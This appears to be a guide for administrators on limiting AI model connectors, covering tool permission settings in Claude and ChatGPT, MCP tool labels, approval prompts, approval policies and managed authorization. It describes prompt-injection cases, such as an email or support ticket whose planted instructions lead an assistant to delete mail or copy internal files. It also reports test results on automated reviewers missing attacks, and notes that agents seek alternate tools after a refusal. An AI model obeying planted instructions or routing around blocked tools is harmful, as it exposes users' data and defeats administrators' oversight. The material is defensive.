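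The risk of a larger final grant seems small, at least with Google's scopes. In Xu's simulation, requesting the narrowest scope at each step nearly always led to a grant as small as possible. For a live chat, the developer can therefore request read access first and add write access through step-up, if the assistant supports it. A job that runs overnight can't rely on step-up, so its developer should run every step once while the user is present, request the scopes those steps need, and limit the job to the folders or sites it works on.

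## Limiting a connector inside the assistant

A company that uses someone else's connector can't change the permissions the connector requests, but it can turn off the tools that write. For example, an employer might want staff to search and summarise their mail with an assistant, but the connector requests `gmail.modify`, which also covers sending and trashing. The employer can accept the scope and then turn off every tool that needs more than read access.

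### The settings in Claude

On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can limit a connector from its Tools tab in the organisation settings, where tools are grouped into categories such as read-only and write/delete. The owner can set a category or a single tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and Anthropic says individual users can't override the choice. To limit the mail connector to reading, the owner blocks the write/delete category. "Needs approval" would not be enough, because a user could still allow a write or deletion with a click.

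Blocking tools one at a time is riskier. Claude's Gmail connector has separate tools for sending, replying and forwarding, so an owner who blocks only the sending tool leaves two other ways to send a message, which an assistant may well find. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents by design look for another way after a user refuses a request.

Enterprise plans also have custom roles, which give each group its own level for each tool. If an employee has several roles, the most permissive one counts. Claude then compares that level with the organisation's setting and applies the stricter of the two. With the levels in the order Blocked < Needs approval < Always allow, the rule is:

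employee's limit = min(organisation's setting, max(settings in the employee's roles))

For example, suppose an organisation sets sending mail to "Needs approval", and an employee belongs to a sales group whose role blocks it and a support group whose role always allows it. The more permissive role applies, but the organisation's setting lowers the result to "Needs approval", so the employee can send mail with approval despite the block in the sales role. Only a block at the organisation level, or in every role the employee has, would prevent this. Employees can choose a stricter setting for themselves but not a looser one.

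These settings are awkward to test. Roles apply only to members whose role is set to "Custom", so an owner who tests the connector from their own account may see tools that staff don't have. Anthropic warns that role changes can take 15 minutes to take effect, and that members see the same message whichever layer blocked a tool. Anthropic's servers enforce the limits, so they apply in the web, desktop and mobile apps and in Claude Code, but not to a connector that an employee runs on their own computer.

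Anthropic's course for administrators recommends starting with read access and adding write tools once a team's work has shown the need. It also warns that removing write access later breaks whatever people have built on it.

### The settings in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has separate controls for what an app can do and when it must ask for approval. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, an administrator enables read or write actions under "Actions" and picks an approval level under "Permissions". The table compares these with Claude's controls.

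| Aim | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent all changes | Block the write/delete tools | Disable the write actions |
| Ask before reading or changing anything | "Needs approval" for every tool | "Always ask" |
| Ask only before changes | "Needs approval" for write/delete tools | "Allow read actions" |
| Let the assistant judge the risk | Auto mode | "Allow low-risk actions" |
| Never ask | "Always allow" | "Allow all actions", for some apps only |

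The "Allow read actions" setting still lets ChatGPT write if the user clicks to approve, so an employer who wants read-only access has to disable the write actions. For apps with no action controls, the employer can only allow or block the whole app.

With "Allow low-risk actions", ChatGPT decides which actions are risky enough to stop. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email, editing a file and changing sharing settings among the actions that may need more review. ChatGPT may refuse a higher-risk action instead of asking. The standard workspace-wide menu doesn't include "Allow all actions", but the option is available to administrators for some individual apps.

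The approval levels apply to conversations. Workspace Agents, which staff can build for recurring jobs, have separate controls that their builders set within the workspace's policies.

ChatGPT can also limit which items some apps reach, which gives a company some of the protection that broad scopes lack. In Enterprise workspaces where these controls are available, an administrator can allow only certain shared drives in Google Drive or certain teams in Microsoft Teams, and can exclude Outlook messages that carry chosen sensitivity labels. An explicitly empty list of allowed drives blocks every shared drive, but clearing the Teams lists removes the restriction. A separate switch controls access to personal files in My Drive.

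Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes similar levels for the coding assistant in VS Code, which is a different product from Microsoft 365 Copilot. By default, the user must confirm any action that their settings don't already approve. At the "Assisted" level, a language model evaluates each call and passes the doubtful ones to the user. "Allow all" removes the prompts.

### What a blocked tool leaves in place

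Blocking a tool doesn't change the provider's grant or the token, so the token in the example still includes `gmail.modify`. Likewise, OpenAI says that changing an app's permission in ChatGPT doesn't revoke the access the user gave it at the provider.

The order in which an administrator disables actions and approves permissions can matter, though. For its Microsoft apps, ChatGPT builds the permission request from the actions that the workspace has selected. Before approving the request, an administrator can keep a permission out of it by disabling every action that needs that permission in all the enabled Microsoft apps. If the administrator disables the actions only after approving, the grant stays broad until somebody narrows it in Microsoft's own settings. Microsoft's confirmation screen offers only "Accept" and "Cancel" for the whole request, so the administrator can't reject individual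 permissions there.

The review page also marks some actions as "Upcoming", meaning that the administrator can approve their permissions before the actions exist. A permission that only upcoming actions use is unnecessary until one of them is available. OpenAI lists the actions under each permission, so an administrator can find these permissions and switch off any that are optional.

### How a tool gets its label

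All these switches work only if someone has sorted the tools into those that read and those that write. The maker of an MCP connector normally does this with optional labels. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four, of which two matter most here. `readOnlyHint` marks tools that change nothing, and `destructiveHint` distinguishes changes that destroy something from changes that only add. A tool without labels counts as one that writes and may destroy something.

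That distinction suits files better than messages. Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer could reasonably label the tool non-destructive, even though the sender can't take the email back. Anthropic's rules for its connector directory use `destructiveHint` more broadly, for any tool that modifies or deletes data. An administrator who wants to relax the prompts for "non-destructive" tools should first check how the connector labels sending.

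The labels are only hints, so a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. When developers first discussed the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an assistant could use a label it can't trust. The compromise was to rely only on labels from trusted servers and to let each assistant decide how much weight to give them. In practice, according to the MCP project, most assistants treat a connector as trusted if someone has installed it.

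Many makers leave the labels out. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the public registry and could start 195 of them. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no labels. Every tool was labelled in 72 of the servers, and none were in 122. The sample covered only packages that people run on their own machines, so hosted connectors such as those in Claude's directory may be labelled more often. Anthropic's submission portal flags any tool that lacks a title or a label.

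A missing label is mostly an inconvenience if the assistant treats unlabeled tools as risky, but not all assistants do. A wrong label is more dangerous, and it can be accidental. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examined tools whose code doesn't match their descriptions and notes that documentation drift can be the cause. For instance, a developer might change an "open message" tool so that it also marks the message as read, but forget to update the label.

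Anthropic's directory rules address one version of this problem by prohibiting any tool that mixes reading and writing, such as a general `api_request` tool that takes the type of request as a parameter. An administrator could not block such a tool's writes without losing its reads. But the first check on a new connector is an automatic scan, and reviewers test each tool only if the connector goes on to the "Verified" label. Anthropic says that even this label is not a security audit and that the developer can change the tools afterwards. Nobody at Anthropic reviews custom connectors.

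A company could have a language model label the tools instead. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 the name, description and input format of 100 tools, many chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes. The model agreed with human labellers on the main action for 90% of the tools and on the full set of actions for 69%. But the labellers worked from the same text, so a false description would have misled both. Trying a doubtful tool in a test account is slower but doesn't rely on the maker's description.

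### Tools that arrive later

A connector may gain new actions after an administrator has reviewed the existing ones. ChatGPT has three policies for new actions: enable all of them, enable only read actions, or disable them all. The second is convenient but relies on each new action being labeled correctly. The third is safest, and it doesn't affect actions that are already on.

In Claude, a role can have a whole connector set to "Always allow", which makes every tool on it available. That would presumably include any tool the developer adds later, unless the organisation's setting is stricter. Blocking the write/delete category should also block a new write tool if it is labelled correctly. For anything sensitive, a dated copy of the tool list is worth keeping and comparing with the current one, especially after the vendor announces a release. The comparison won't reveal a change in what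 an existing tool does, since the developer can alter that on the server without changing the tool's name or label.

### What the person sees

If the employer does want the assistant to write, the usual safeguard is an approval prompt, which works only if people can judge what it shows. In late 2025, according to Zhu and colleagues, Claude showed the tool's name and arguments before each call to a custom connector. ChatGPT's approval card describes the app and the proposed action. Most people would notice a wrong recipient or an unexpected deletion in such a prompt, but they would have more trouble judging a message identifier or a search whose results they haven't seen.

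Prompts are most useful when the assistant requests permission for a different kind of action than it has been taking. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks for a reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The assistant has been reading mail and now requests permission to send and delete. The user only wanted a reply, so the word "delete" reveals the attack. If the user had already chosen "Always allow" for that permission, no prompt would have appeared.

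Unclear approval prompts have contributed to agents damaging files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 (including some of the same reports), the prompt contained too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Most connector tools perform one named action, so their prompts should be easier to understand than a coding agent's.

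*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. For a mailbox, this would take only a few words, such as "recoverable for 30 days" when trashing an email and "can't be undone" when sending one.

### How often people approve

The best figures on real approvals come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), though they cover coding commands rather than connectors. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless approval, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Stronger evidence is that 62% of users had either turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

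To find out whether people catch a bad command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not on what. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. The published totals give this breakdown:

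| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for a new default in its own product, but neither point explains why the same kind of tester, in the same test environment, refused so many fewer after 50 prompts.

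Claude Code users do read some requests, since they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. People may disagree with plans more often, but the gap suggests that an assistant should ask the user to approve "archive these 40 messages and send two replies" once, as a plan, before it starts on the 42 actions.

Yan's main experiment is closer to everyday connector use. The 113 participants had no professional software background, and each supervised a simulated day of 18 actions in areas such as email, travel and purchases. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

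| Who decided | Unrequested actions that ran |
|---|---|
| The user, each time | About 40% |
| An automated reviewer | About 46% |
| The user's standing rules | About 60% |

(The percentages are calculated from the counts and differences that Yan reports.) Standing rules did worst because people mostly left the decision for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, users had approved 133 when asked. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but the time saved was no longer reliable once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules.

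People who saw every action did far better here than Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Their sessions were shorter, and more than a third of the actions were wrong, which would keep anyone alert. Unwanted actions in a real mailbox are rare and come after many harmless ones, so Yan's 40% is probably optimistic. The automated reviewer did much worse than Anthropic's. One likely reason is that an unrequested email is harder to recognize than a dangerous command, since it may look ordinary to a reviewer who doesn't know exactly what the user wanted.

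For the employer in the example, "ask" is therefore a poor substitute for deciding in advance. If the job never requires sending mail, blocking the tool prevents anyone from carelessly approving a request to send it.

### Asking less often

Fewer prompts might get more attention. Zhu and colleagues estimated how many a mailbox would produce under MiniScope, which asks for a scope and then lets the assistant use every method that the scope covers. This was a simulation with no real users in it. A language model wrote about 500 requests to represent three months of typical Gmail use, and the researchers simulated four kinds of user:

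- one who always chose "Always allow"
- one who always chose "Allow once"
- one who chose "Always allow" only for read-only permissions
- one played by a language model with instructions to be careful about security

MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. Over 500 requests, that would be 90 to 300 prompts, or roughly one to three a day. The user who always chose "Always allow" had to confirm only the first few requests, so the range presumably covers only the other three types of user. Asking about each method separately would have produced about four times as many prompts for the user played by a language model.

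The simulation measures how often a person would have to answer a prompt, but not how well they would answer. A simulated user doesn't get tired, and *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that real people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Still, one to three prompts a day is far fewer than the 50 in one session at which Anthropic's testers had nearly stopped catching anything.

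### When a model approves instead

Anthropic is moving Claude away from approval prompts. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators will get an email before it becomes their default. Users can still choose "Manually approve" or "Skip all approvals". Anthropic says that in the latter, nothing automatically checks Claude's actions.

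Anthropic also commissioned an outside test with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol with the automated review in OpenAI's Codex. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude's latest models with the permission checks turned off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own and the result is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works. A separate set of attacks aimed at the reviewer gives better evidence, and the reviewer still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. These were synthetic attacks on coding sessions, harsher than normal use, and the rate for connectors may be different.

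It isn't clear how auto mode affects a tool that an owner has set to "Needs approval". According to Anthropic's guide to roles, Claude asks before each call to such a tool. But under Anthropic's rules for connector developers, confirmation can also depend on the conversation's permission setting, and Claude's Gmail connector asks before sending except in auto mode. An owner who wants a person to see every email before it is sent should test this setting in auto mode, and block the sending tools if no prompt appears.

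## Deciding which connectors an organisation allows

Before an administrator restricts a connector's tools, somebody has to decide whether the organisation should have the connector at all. The procedure has five steps:

1. List what people have already connected.
2. Classify each connector by the data it reaches and its power to change that data.
3. Approve or refuse it.
4. Choose who gets it.
5. Set a date to review the decision.

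### Listing and classifying connectors

The provider's records are the best starting point because they include connections that the assistant's administrator can't see, such as those from employees' personal Claude accounts. Google, for example, lists the outside apps that have accessed an organisation's data, with the number of users and the scopes each app requests. An administrator can download the list as a spreadsheet. A new app usually takes 24 to 48 hours to appear.

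The user counts can show connections made outside the company's workspace. If Google counts 60 users of an assistant's app, but only 45 employees have connected Google in the company's workspace, some of the other 15 probably used personal accounts with the assistant.

Providers publish lists of permissions they consider risky. These lists help with classification, but they differ. Google's list of high-risk scopes includes most Drive scopes, but not `drive.file`. It also includes the main Gmail scopes, even `gmail.readonly`, which lets a connector read a whole mailbox but not change anything.

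Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* lists the delegated permissions that employees can't approve for themselves by default, including those to read mail, calendars, chats and every file the user can open. `Mail.Send` is not on the list, so an employee may be able to approve a program that only sends mail. An administrator should still classify that program as high risk.

A connector can also leak data even if it has no access to any account. Stanford University's *Available Connectors for AI Services* tells staff to keep restricted or unpublished research data out of their queries to research connectors such as Elicit, because the vendor may log those queries. A reviewer should ask what the assistant sends to a connector as well as what it gets back.

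### Approving or refusing

Several universities publish their procedures. Dartmouth reviews each connector separately because each creates a new flow of data, and checks that the vendor has suitable data-handling agreements. Syracuse University's *Requesting a Claude Connector* describes a review that relies on the vendor's SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of its security controls. Without one, the university may be unable to approve the connector. The report gives evidence of how well the vendor protects tokens, but not of whether the connector needs all the scopes it requests, so the reviewer still has to compare those scopes with what the connector's tools do.

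An organisation may allow a connector in one assistant but not in another. Harvard University's *AI Connectors* lists GitHub as approved for all four of the university's assistants, but SharePoint for only one. Stanford has disabled Claude's Zoom, Microsoft 365 and Google file connectors for its School of Medicine, without exceptions. It disables only Zoom in ChatGPT for the same people, probably because it has approved ChatGPT, but not Claude, for patients' health information.

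A listing in an assistant's directory is weak evidence that a connector is safe. By default, Anthropic labels a connector "Community" if it passes an automatic scan, and Claude shows users a reminder that nobody has reviewed it in depth. The label doesn't limit what the connector's tools can do once someone connects it.

Vendors may also offer two versions of the same connector. Anthropic's *Directory vs custom* describes a listed version with safe defaults and a separate address with "elevated permissions" for enterprise customers. These customers add that address as a custom connector, so Anthropic's review of the listed version doesn't cover it. The approval record should therefore include the connector's exact address as well as its name.

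For custom connectors in ChatGPT, the organisation is responsible for checking that the connector's server is safe. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" snapshot of the tools an administrator approved. If the developer changes a tool's definition, the administrator must review the change before ChatGPT adopts it, and new tools start switched off. But ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators of these changes, so they may only find out when a tool stops working.

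Dartmouth re-reviews an approved connector only if its scope changes. That rule could miss a new send tool added to a Gmail connector whose scope already allows sending, so a fixed review date is safer. Slack handles scope changes well. According to Slack's *Manage app requests for your workspace*, an administrator can refuse an app's new scopes while members keep using the existing version.

### Choosing who gets it

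How precisely an organisation can assign connectors depends on its plan.

| Plan | Connectors at the start | Different access for different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Team | Off until an owner adds each one | No |
| Claude Enterprise | Off until an owner adds each one | Yes, through limits on roles |
| ChatGPT Business | On | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | A selected set on in new workspaces, later additions generally off | Yes |

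ChatGPT Business needs the quickest attention because OpenAI leaves its apps on by default. Google Drive actions for Docs, Sheets and Slides are also on by default there, but off by default on Enterprise and Edu. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) advises administrators of new Enterprise and Edu workspaces to review the preselected apps before letting other users in.

Members can request connectors by default on Claude's Team plan, but on Enterprise an owner has to turn requests on first. According to Anthropic, an owner can approve a request, decline it, or decline it and block further requests for that connector.

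OpenAI's white paper recommends starting with a pilot group whose members have different rights at the provider. The members run the same prompts, and the administrator checks that each person's answers draw only on material that person may open.

### The assistant's list and the provider's controls

An assistant's list of allowed connectors applies only to people using the organisation's workspace. An employee who can't use a Gmail connector there could try to connect their work mailbox to a personal Claude account or another company's assistant. The mailbox provider can stop this, because every such connection needs its approval.

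| Provider | What members can do by default | How to tighten it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Approve any third-party app | Block unreviewed apps, or restrict services such as Gmail and Drive |
| Microsoft 365 | Approve apps, but not most access to mail, calendars, chats or shared files | Write a custom consent policy |
| GitHub, OAuth apps | Request an owner's approval, in new organisations | Keep the restriction on |
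| GitHub, GitHub Apps | Install many apps on repositories they administer | Let only owners install apps |
| Slack | Install apps without approval | Require approval |

These settings differ in whether they cut off existing connections. When a Google administrator restricts a service, Google revokes the tokens of apps that the administrator hasn't trusted. GitHub cuts off unapproved OAuth apps as soon as an owner first turns on its restrictions, according to GitHub's *About OAuth app access restrictions*. But in Slack, a restricted app that is already installed keeps working until someone uninstalls it, according to Slack's *Manage app approval for your workspace*.

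Google's controls can also narrow a grant. If an administrator sets an app to "Specific Google data", the app can request only the scopes the administrator has listed. A company that wants ChatGPT to read Drive but not change it can leave `drive` off the list and turn off the ChatGPT actions that need it. If the two settings don't match, employees may be unable to connect. Leaving a scope off Google's list keeps it out of the token, which blocking a tool in the assistant does not do. This wouldn't work for ChatGPT's Gmail app, because `gmail.modify` is the only Gmail scope on OpenAI's list.

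Another Google setting restricts Drive but lets users approve scopes that aren't high risk. A connector that uses `drive.file` and a file picker then works without a review, while one that requests access to read the whole Drive needs an administrator's approval.

In 2025, Microsoft changed its default so that employees could no longer approve third-party access to files and sites themselves but could ask an administrator to do so. Topedia's *Configuring a custom app consent policy in Entra ID using Microsoft Graph* (2025) quotes the notice. The change didn't affect organisations that already had custom consent settings, so some of them may still have looser rules.

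If several Microsoft consent policies apply to an employee, only one has to allow the request. An administrator who adds a strict policy for the finance department must therefore also check the default policy for all employees. In Claude's tool settings, by contrast, the stricter setting applies.

GitHub Apps and OAuth apps need separate attention. Repository administrators can install a GitHub App unless it asks for organisation permissions or the "repository administration" permission, so they could install one with write access to code. An organisation can restrict OAuth apps, but members can still authorize certain "privileged" ones.

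### Keeping work accounts out of personal assistants

Provider approval normally applies to an app, which may serve both company and personal accounts. In June 2026, a user asked on Atlassian Community how to let a company's Claude accounts use Atlassian's MCP server while keeping personal ones out. Filtering by domain didn't help, because both kinds of account connect from claude.ai.

Verified-domain restrictions stop employees from connecting work accounts to their personal assistant accounts. The company proves that it owns a domain such as acme.com, and the assistant's maker then refuses to connect any acme.com account to a workspace outside the company. If Alice signs in to a personal ChatGPT account and tries to connect the mailbox alice@acme.com, the connection fails, and she has to use the company's workspace instead.

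| Route to a work mailbox | Assistant's list | Provider's approval | Verified-domain restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved connector in the company's workspace | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Personal account with the company's assistant | No effect | Usually no effect once the company has approved the app | Stops new connections |
| Another assistant | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
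| Uploading a downloaded copy of the mail | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Organisations on Claude Enterprise can turn on the restriction themselves, while those on ChatGPT Enterprise have to ask OpenAI's support team to do it. On Claude's Team plan, administrators can only block new personal accounts on the company's domain, according to Anthropic's *Claim and migrate accounts on your domain*. An employee could still sign up with a private address and connect the work mailbox.

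Claude's version covers 21 connectors. ChatGPT's covers 29, including GitHub, which Claude's does not cover. Even in ChatGPT, the check uses the email domain of the connected account, so it would probably miss a developer who uses a GitHub account registered to a private address.

Neither version disconnects accounts that people connected earlier. Claude's version also allows the connection if the provider doesn't share the account's identity, as with some Canva accounts for schools. It doesn't tell administrators about failed attempts. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* describes the setting as a safeguard against accidents, not against deliberate copying.

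Employees may also connect a personal mailbox to the company's assistant. An assistant that can read company files and send from a private mailbox could move company data out of the organisation. For some apps, ChatGPT has a separate setting, "Manage domains", which limits the accounts that members can connect. If the list is empty, every domain is allowed. Claude's domain restriction doesn't prevent employees from connecting a personal mailbox.

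### Approving ChatGPT's Microsoft apps

ChatGPT's apps for Outlook, Teams and SharePoint often need approval from two people. One manages the ChatGPT workspace, and the other can approve permissions for the whole company in Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's service for accounts and sign-in.

1. The ChatGPT administrator selects the actions that employees should have.
2. ChatGPT shows the Microsoft Graph permissions to request, and lists under each one the actions that use it.
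3. The ChatGPT administrator turns off any optional permissions, and drops required ones by disabling the actions that need them.
4. The Entra administrator checks that the confirmation screen names the right organisation and OpenAI's verified application, then accepts or cancels the entire request.
5. The ChatGPT administrator checks that the chosen actions are on, and employees connect or reconnect their accounts.

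Suppose the company wants the Outlook connector to be read-only. The ChatGPT administrator disables the action that sends mail, but `Mail.Send` remains in the permission request. The list under that permission would show which other action still requires it, perhaps in another Microsoft app. Once the administrator disables that action too, the permission is no longer requested.

Microsoft records the grant for OpenAI's application as a whole, so one grant may serve several ChatGPT apps. An Entra administrator who reviews only the Outlook app could miss permissions that the company approved for SharePoint. Removing a permission because the Outlook app no longer uses it may also break an action in Teams.

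ChatGPT marks a permission "Approved" if it was part of the last approval that someone completed through ChatGPT. An Entra administrator may have revoked it since, so only the record in Entra shows whether the permission is still granted.

Claude's Microsoft 365 connector gives the approver less choice. According to Anthropic's set-up guide, a Microsoft administrator sees a single list that includes write permissions such as `Mail.Send` and `Files.ReadWrite.All`, and accepting it approves the whole list for every user. Slack offers the most choice at the approval screen, where the approver can pick among any scopes the developer has marked as optional.

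### A 200-person firm

A hypothetical firm of 200 people uses Microsoft 365 and GitHub. Forty employees write software, 20 answer customers' support tickets, and 140 work in sales, finance and other offices. The firm wants to give these groups different connectors and keep work accounts out of personal assistants. It chooses ChatGPT Enterprise because neither Claude Team nor ChatGPT Business offers both controls. Claude Team is also limited to 150 seats, according to Classmethod's *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise*.

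| Connector | Decision | Who gets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook Email | Reading only | 180 people, all except support | Staff mostly want to find and summarize mail, and a stranger's email may contain planted instructions |
| SharePoint | Reading only, on project sites | The same 180 | Search needs many files, but not those of HR or finance |
| GitHub | Reading only, in selected repositories | 40 developers | Nobody else needs the code, and a change to it could start a build |
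| Support tickets, a custom connector | Reading and replying | 20 support staff | Replying is their job |

Support staff don't get the Outlook or SharePoint connectors because a ticket with planted instructions, as in the attack on Atlassian's server, could make the assistant copy an internal file into its reply. They can still open mail and files themselves.

Salespeople ask for a tool that saves drafts in Outlook. The tool needs the `Mail.ReadWrite` permission, which would also let the connector delete their other mail. The firm refuses, so the salespeople copy drafts from the chat into Outlook. This is a small but daily nuisance for 140 office workers, so the firm agrees to reconsider at the first review.

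The firm asks OpenAI to turn on the verified-domain restriction before its Entra administrator approves the Microsoft permissions. Microsoft's default currently stops employees from connecting their work mail to personal ChatGPT accounts, because they can't approve `Mail.Read` themselves. Once the administrator approves it for everyone, employees will probably be able to connect personal accounts too, if those accounts use the same OpenAI application.

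On the provider side, the firm writes a consent policy that lets employees approve only low-risk delegated permissions for apps from verified publishers, and it removes any looser policy that would still apply. On GitHub, it lets only owners install GitHub Apps. Developers who want an agent to change code need Codex, which OpenAI governs through separate settings, so the firm decides separately whether to allow it.

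Twelve people from different departments test the connectors for a month. A salesperson's search turns up a spreadsheet of salaries on a project site. The connector is working correctly, because SharePoint allows everyone in the firm to open that file, but few people would have found it without the assistant. The firm corrects the file's permissions and checks the other project sites before giving the connector to everyone else.

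The firm keeps new actions off by default and plans a review for June 2027. The administrator will then compare the permissions granted in Entra with the actions in use, check whether anyone still uses each connector, and reconsider the request for drafts.

If the firm later allows the model to send email, it can use ChatGPT's "parameter constraints" to restrict the values that the model may pass to a tool. For example, an administrator could limit email recipients to the firm's own domain, so that the model could not use that tool to send data to an outsider, even when following a planted instruction.

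### The cost of a strict list

A strict list of allowed connectors may lead people to use assistants that the organisation doesn't control. Dartmouth's review can take up to two weeks, and Syracuse may finish a simple one within a few business days if the vendor's SOC 2 report is easy to get. Connecting a mailbox to a personal account takes a minute if nothing blocks it. The four universities' policies give no figures for unapproved use, so they don't show whether slower reviews increase it.

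The risk of refusing a connector depends on which controls are strict. If the organisation restricts only the assistant's list of connectors, employees can easily turn to an unapproved app, which may have broader permissions and no company oversight. If the provider also blocks unapproved apps, the main alternative is to upload files by hand. That can still leak the files, but it doesn't give an outside service lasting access to the whole account.

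Administrators can learn which tools people want from the requests they receive. If an organisation blocks requests, it loses that information, and someone who can't ask may be more likely to look for a way around the block. GitHub's *Controlling who can request apps for your organization is now generally available* (2026) describes a setting that prevents both members and outside collaborators from requesting apps. GitHub suggests limiting requests if a large organisation receives too many to review.

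Approving low-risk requests automatically is a better way to reduce the queue. Slack lets administrators write rules that approve, refuse or forward requests. Google can automatically allow connectors that reach only user-selected files, and Microsoft's consent policies can do the same for permissions the organisation has classified as low risk. Reviewers then have more time for connectors that read whole mailboxes or change shared files, where a two-week wait is easier to justify.

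## Issuing access through company logins and service accounts

After an organisation has approved a connector, each employee normally still has to sign in to it and accept its permissions. With 200 employees and five connectors, that can mean 1,000 consent screens. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* warns of "consent fatigue", in which people approve requests blindly. A company can avoid these screens by issuing each employee's access through the company login, or by giving the assistant its own account.

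### From the company login to the connector's token

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project declared its Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension stable in June 2026. The extension moves the decision to grant access from the employee to the company's identity provider, the service that runs its login, such as Okta. The identity provider signs a short-lived assertion, called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). MCP's *Identity assertion* gives its meaning as "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server". Okta calls the arrangement Cross App Access.

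The technical draft by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, sets out the exchange. For an employee who asks Claude about open tasks in an issue tracker, it would go like this:

1. The employee signs in to Claude through the company login. The identity provider gives Claude a token that confirms who the employee is.
2. Claude asks the identity provider for an assertion addressed to the tracker, and lists the scopes it wants, such as `read` and `write`.
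3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, which can depend on the employee's groups and role. It may grant only some of the scopes.
4. The identity provider returns the signed assertion, which names the employee, Claude, the tracker and the granted scopes. In the draft's example it lasts 300 seconds.
5. Claude sends the assertion to the tracker's authorization server with its own credentials. The server checks the signature, the expiry time, and that the assertion is for this server and this client. It then issues an access token.
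6. Claude uses the access token to call the tracker.

The employee never sees the tracker's consent screen, because the company's policy takes its place. Claude still acts with that employee's rights.

Both the identity provider and the tracker can narrow the request:

scopes in the access token ⊆ scopes in the assertion ⊆ scopes requested

The tracker ultimately determines which permissions the access token includes. In a mailing-list discussion of the draft, Aaron Parecki gave the example of a chat app that leaves `channels:join` out of the access token even if the assertion contains it.

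Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors* tells developers to keep a list of trusted identity providers for each customer. Without one, a stranger could set up an identity provider and sign assertions for another company's employees. The server must also know Claude's client identifier in advance, so a connector that only registers assistants dynamically can't use this method.

### What central control can and can't add

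With managed authorization, an administrator chooses once which scopes Claude may request, then narrows them for particular roles. A company could let project managers read and write in the tracker and give everyone else only `read`, which keeps `write` out of most employees' tokens. Setting the same limit in the identity provider, where possible, guards against a mistake in Claude's settings.

Issuing access through company logins can also replace riskier workarounds. In Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, the security chief of the database service Supabase says that people could previously use Supabase through Claude only if they were organisation owners or had personal access tokens.

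If an administrator selects `write` for a connector that only needs to search, every employee who uses the connector is affected, and none of them sees a permission list that might reveal the mistake. The administrator should therefore work out the smallest set of scopes the connector needs before turning it on.

A company that controls access centrally still can't create a scope that the provider never defined. If the tracker offers only `read` and `write`, the company can't issue a token for a single project, or one that allows comments but not deletions. An assertion can carry the structured requests described earlier, but the tracker would have to support them.

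The scopes the company chooses also apply only to the token for the connector's server, not to any second token the server uses to reach a separate provider.

### Who supports it now

Claude offers managed authorization to Team and Enterprise customers, with Okta as the only identity provider. Anthropic lists ten supported connectors: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Datadog, Figma, Granola, Linear, Notion, Slack and Supabase. Google, Microsoft 365 and GitHub are not on the list, so this method doesn't yet help with most of the mail, file and code connectors described earlier. WorkOS says Exa, Miro and Zoom are next, and reports that Microsoft's VS Code gained support in June.

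Other identity providers are adding support. The open-source Keycloak can work with ID-JAGs. In November, Okta announced that its products for AI agents would accept compatible identity providers such as Ping, Descope and Oracle, according to クラウド Watch's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表* (2026). Any of these may not work with Claude, because the identity provider, the assistant and the connector's authorization server must all work together, according to Model Context Protocol. The ID-JAG specification is still a draft, so the details may change. Its May version was due to expire on 22 November.

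To set up a connector in Claude, an administrator confirms the Okta connection, runs a test, and selects the roles and scopes. Selecting a single custom role limits a pilot to one team.

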